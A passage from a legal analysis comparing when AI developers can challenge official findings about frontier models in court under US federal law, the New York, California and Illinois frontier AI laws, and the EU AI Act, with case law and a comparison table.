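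Congress could remove most of these doubts with a sentence or two of statute. It could provide that a threshold finding is final agency action on the day the Director signs it, and that the developer has 60 days from receiving it to petition a named court. It should also specify whether a developer that misses the deadline can still dispute the finding in a penalty case. The developer would still need a concrete injury to sue, because Congress can waive the APA's finality rule but not the Constitution's standing requirement.

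### Arguments over early review

The main argument for postponing review is that an order may need to take effect quickly. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so an order that arrives after a month of litigation may be useless. But a lawsuit does not have to delay an order, and both House bills keep emergency orders in force while the developer challenges them. The need for speed justifies that rule more clearly than it justifies postponing review for 45 days.

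Lawsuits also take up officials' time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about 30 staff, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A few cases at once would occupy many of the people who run the tests.

Early review could also discourage candid warnings. An evaluator who discovers that a model can break into hospital networks should be able to tell the developer and the hospitals that day. If every warning could lead to a lawsuit, agency lawyers would want to approve the wording first, and some warnings would come late or not at all. This is a strong reason for courts not to review findings that only inform people, but a weaker one once officials use a finding to stop a release.

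The June shutdown, on the other hand, illustrates the risk of error. Rasser recounts that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary. Commerce acted about a day later, with no public written record and no known independent check. Bullock objects that the company got no due process, but takes no position on whether the controls were wise. A judge could not have repeated the tests, but the prospect of review might have made officials write down their evidence and have someone check it.

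Rasser would have an agency examine an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary, proportionate remedy if necessary, and issue a full written determination within 30 days. Restrictions would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and courts would review the result. This plan would give a developer written reasons sooner than the FRONTIER Act would, but it does not specify whether a court could intervene during those 30 days.

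Early review also protects developers from coercion. The power to halt a product for 45 days without facing a judge gives an official strong leverage, even unused. A developer losing millions of dollars a day might accept conditions that no statute authorises. The bill limits this power by banning repeat provisional orders and requiring the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days. Neither limit would help a developer that accepted conditions before the Secretary issued an order.

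Congress could answer much of this objection without slowing an emergency order. It could have the district court decide within about a week whether the Secretary had substantial evidence for a provisional order, reviewing classified material in private if necessary. The order would stay in force until the court ruled. The drawback is that some rulings would be rushed and based on incomplete records, when wrongly lifting an order could do far more damage than wrongly leaving it in place.

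## Findings by US states and the European Commission

*Bennett* interprets the federal APA, which applies only to agencies of the US government. A state court reviewing a state agency follows that state's law, and the EU courts follow the EU treaties. *Bennett* therefore does not determine whether a developer can challenge a finding by a state official or the European Commission before any penalty. In the states the question is mostly hypothetical for now, because none of the three main frontier AI laws has an official decide how capable a particular model is, whereas EU law does provide for such a decision.

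### What triggers duties in New York, California and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can check both its training compute and its revenue in its own records.

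Under these laws, the developer sets capability thresholds in its own safety framework and carries out the assessments. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer also publishes a summary of the assessment results when it releases a model. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act amendments and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain matching provisions.

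The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came a little closer to an official judgment of danger, because it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a replacement and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such ban.

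State officials mostly receive documents. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, gets incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but its recommendations don't change anyone's duties. Under the law, the Department should favor definitions that a company can apply before it starts training. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of large developers, but only to show which have filed a disclosure statement.

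Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as the most significant difference from the other two laws. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law and does not have to decide what any model can do. The Act penalises developers that fail to get the audit done but sets no separate penalty for a bad result.

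### State penalties and the developer's own findings

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and allows only the Attorney General to sue for it. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also in a suit by the attorney general. After notice and a hearing, an agency in either of those states can also fine a company $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement or leaving false information uncorrected.

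All three states penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer's own finding can have legal force. If a company's framework promises stronger security once a model can automate much of its research, and the company determines that a model has reached that point, it must provide the security or risk a penalty. Anthropic's determination in November that it had met its AI research threshold could therefore have legal force in California, if that threshold is part of the framework it published under SB 53.

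If an attorney general believed that a developer had wrongly cleared a model, the state would have to prove this to a judge in a penalty case. The developer would have no earlier official finding to challenge, so it would have to wait for the state to sue. It would then probably get a fuller hearing than under the APA, because the judge would not be confined to an agency's record.

### Article 78 and the writ of mandate

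None of the three laws has a provision on court review, so each state's general rules apply. Those rules could already govern a dispute over a daily penalty, and they would matter far more if an agency began making threshold findings.

In New York, a company challenges a state agency's decision through an Article 78 proceeding. It must sue within four months of the day the decision becomes final and binding on it, and asking the agency to reconsider does not extend that deadline. Under *Best Payphones* (2005), a decision by the state's highest court, the agency must have reached a definitive position that inflicts "actual, concrete injury", and the injury must be one that neither further agency action nor steps available to the company could prevent or significantly reduce. The word "injury" may leave more room for commercial harm than *Bennett*'s "legal consequences", but the second requirement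 can be strict. In *Ranco Sand & Stone v. Vecchio* (2016), a town board found that a landowner's rezoning request might have significant environmental effects, which obliged the landowner to prepare an expensive impact statement. The court held that the landowner had sued too soon because the board might still grant the request.

California's main route is a petition for a writ of mandate, a court order requiring an agency to do its duty or correct an unlawful decision. If the law required a hearing at which the agency took evidence and decided the facts, the developer would seek administrative mandate under section 1094.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which covers a "final administrative order or decision". Otherwise it would seek ordinary mandate under section 1085. After a formal state hearing, the developer usually has 30 days to file from the date the agency can no longer reconsider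 its decision. The deadline for ordinary mandate is often three years. The developer must also have no other plain, speedy and adequate remedy. In *California Water Impact Network v. Newhall County Water District* (2008), a state appeals court refused to review a water supplier's assessment that there was enough water for a proposed industrial park. The assessment was technical advice to the city, and opponents could challenge it once the city approved the project. A California agency that scored a model for another agency's use would rely on that case to oppose review.

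A developer that thinks a state law itself violates the US Constitution can sue state officials in federal court. Under *Susan B. Anthony List* and *First Choice*, the developer would need to face a credible threat of enforcement or some other present injury before suing.

### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including American developers. It imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models.

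Under Article 51, a model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding, using criteria in an annex, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy and number of individual and business users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

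Article 52 requires a provider, the Act's term for the developer or seller of a model, to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capability condition or the provider learns that it will. With the notice, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk. The Act has no express provision pausing a provider's duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

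The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that a provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment only after six months, with new evidence and for reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the request fails, the provider must wait another six months before trying again. The deadline for going to court is two months, so a provider cannot delay a lawsuit to see whether reassessment solves the problem. A complaint that the designation was wrong from the start belongs in court anyway.

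Article 55 sets out the extra duties. A provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties apply whether the model entered the class through the presumption or by a Commission decision.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

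### The 2026 amendments and enforcement so far

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems its most consequential change. High-risk systems are a separate category defined by their use, such as recruitment. The amendments also clarify when the AI Office supervises a system built on the same company's model, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. No known amendment changes the procedure in Articles 51 and 52.

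The AI Office does most of this work, but it is not a separate agency. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), references to the Office mean the Commission. A provider would therefore sue the Commission, and would not have to work out, as in the United States, whether a junior office had power to decide.

The Commission is not known to have designated any model, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. The presumption probably explains much of this, since most frontier models pass 10^25 operations and enter the class without a decision. Enforcement began with formal requests for information, which the Office first sent to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October,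 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the rules' first enforcement test.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the EU AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. If the Commission designated a model based on its own tests, it would have to make and defend those choices itself.

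### The EU test for a challengeable act

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the EU courts to annul a Commission act that is addressed to it and intended to have legal effects. The company normally has two months from notification to file, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The General Court hears the case first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

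The leading case on timing is *IBM v Commission* (1981). In December 1980 the Commission told IBM that it had opened competition proceedings, and sent a statement of objections setting out how it thought IBM had abused a dominant position. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both steps. The Court held that a company can challenge only a measure whose binding legal effects bring about "a distinct change" in the company's legal position. In a procedure with several stages, that means the measure stating the Commission's definitive position at the end, not a provisional step towards it. The statement of objections only gave IBM a chance to reply, so IBM had to wait for the final decision before it could sue.

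The US Supreme Court had reached much the same result in *Standard Oil* eleven months earlier. The European test also resembles *Bennett* because it depends on a document's effect rather than its name. It may be narrower, though, because *IBM* concerns the challenger's own legal position. In *Tozzi*, the D.C. Circuit counted the duties triggered by the carcinogen listing as legal effects even though they fell on people other than the challenger. A developer whose customers alone acquired new duties would therefore have a harder case in the EU courts.

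A designation under Article 52 of the EU AI Act should easily qualify as an act that the provider can challenge in court. The Commission would address it to the provider, it would end the procedure, and it would apply the duties in Article 55 to a model that was not previously subject to them. An alert from the scientific panel would almost certainly not qualify, because the Commission would still have to decide how to respond.

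It is less clear whether a provider can challenge the Commission's rejection of its rebuttal. The Commission could argue that the duties came from the presumption in the Act, so the rejection changed nothing. The provider could answer that accepting the rebuttal would have freed it from those duties. The provider probably has the better argument, since EU courts generally allow a challenge to a refusal when the requested decision would have had legal effects. A provider that passed 10^25 operations but sent no arguments would have no Commission decision to challenge.

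### Platforms that sued over designation

Three large platforms have sued over comparable EU designations without waiting for a fine. One of them, TikTok's owner ByteDance, challenged its designation as a "gatekeeper", a status that carries extra duties under the Digital Markets Act. Like the AI Act, that Act uses numerical presumptions, including one based on 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lets a company try to rebut them. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments and designated it on 5 September 2023. ByteDance sued on 16 November, almost at the end of its time limit and about four months before the main duties began.

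The General Court's president refused to suspend ByteDance's designation in February 2024, and the court dismissed the case that July. ByteDance had argued that its market value came mainly from business outside Europe and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies. The court replied that the market value still showed ByteDance's financial strength, and that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. An AI provider that passes the computing threshold should expect similar difficulty in showing that its model should be treated as an exception.

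Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both sued under the Digital Services Act, which places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando had 83 million visitors but argued that only the roughly 30 million who saw other sellers' goods should count. In September 2025 the General Court held that the Commission could count everyone, because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen those goods. A developer with poor records of its training runs could lose a dispute over the AI Act's threshold in the same way.

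Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the risks the law was meant to address. The General Court rejected this argument in November 2025, leaving legislators wide discretion. Amazon had briefly won a suspension of its duty to publish a library of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice lifted the suspension in March 2024. ByteDance appealed its loss, and Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal too.

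The General Court decided all three cases on their merits. None of the companies had to break the rules before suing, and Amazon's case shows that a company challenging its own designation can also challenge the underlying threshold. ByteDance got a judgment in eight months under an expedited procedure, but Zalando waited 26 months and Amazon 28. An AI provider should ask for the expedited procedure, because an ordinary case could easily last longer than its model is in use.

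Companies can win such cases on technical grounds. In 2020 the Commission classified some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The classification imposed labelling duties, and manufacturers and suppliers sued. The General Court annulled it in 2022 because the experts the Commission relied on had made a manifest error in assessing a key study. They had used the density of single particles and overlooked that the particles clump into less dense agglomerates, which fill more of the lung. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2025. EU judges usually defer to the Commission on complex science, but they check whether it considered the relevant evidence.

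A provider that misses the two-month deadline would probably lose its objections permanently. In *TWD* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a company that could plainly have challenged a Commission decision in time cannot dispute its validity later in a national court. EU courts apply the same rule to a company that tries to reopen an earlier individual decision while contesting a later one. A designated provider facing a fine could still deny that it broke its duties, but it would struggle to argue that the Commission should never have designated its model. *McLaughlin* gives an American developer a better chance of raising a late defence, at least on the meaning of a statute that does not address later challenges.

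### The four systems compared

The state entries describe how courts would treat a finding if an agency had the power to make one.

| | Official finding about a particular model | When a company can sue over it | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Covered frontier model designation, with no known legal consequences | The agency has finished deciding, and the finding has legal consequences | Six years under the APA, often 30 to 60 days under a special review statute |
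| New York | None | The agency's position is definitive and causes a concrete injury that later steps cannot prevent or greatly reduce | Four months |
| California | None | The decision is final and the company has no other adequate remedy | Usually 30 days after a formal hearing, often three years otherwise |
| European Union | Systemic-risk designation, though none is known so far | The decision is definitive and changes the company's legal position | Two months and ten days |
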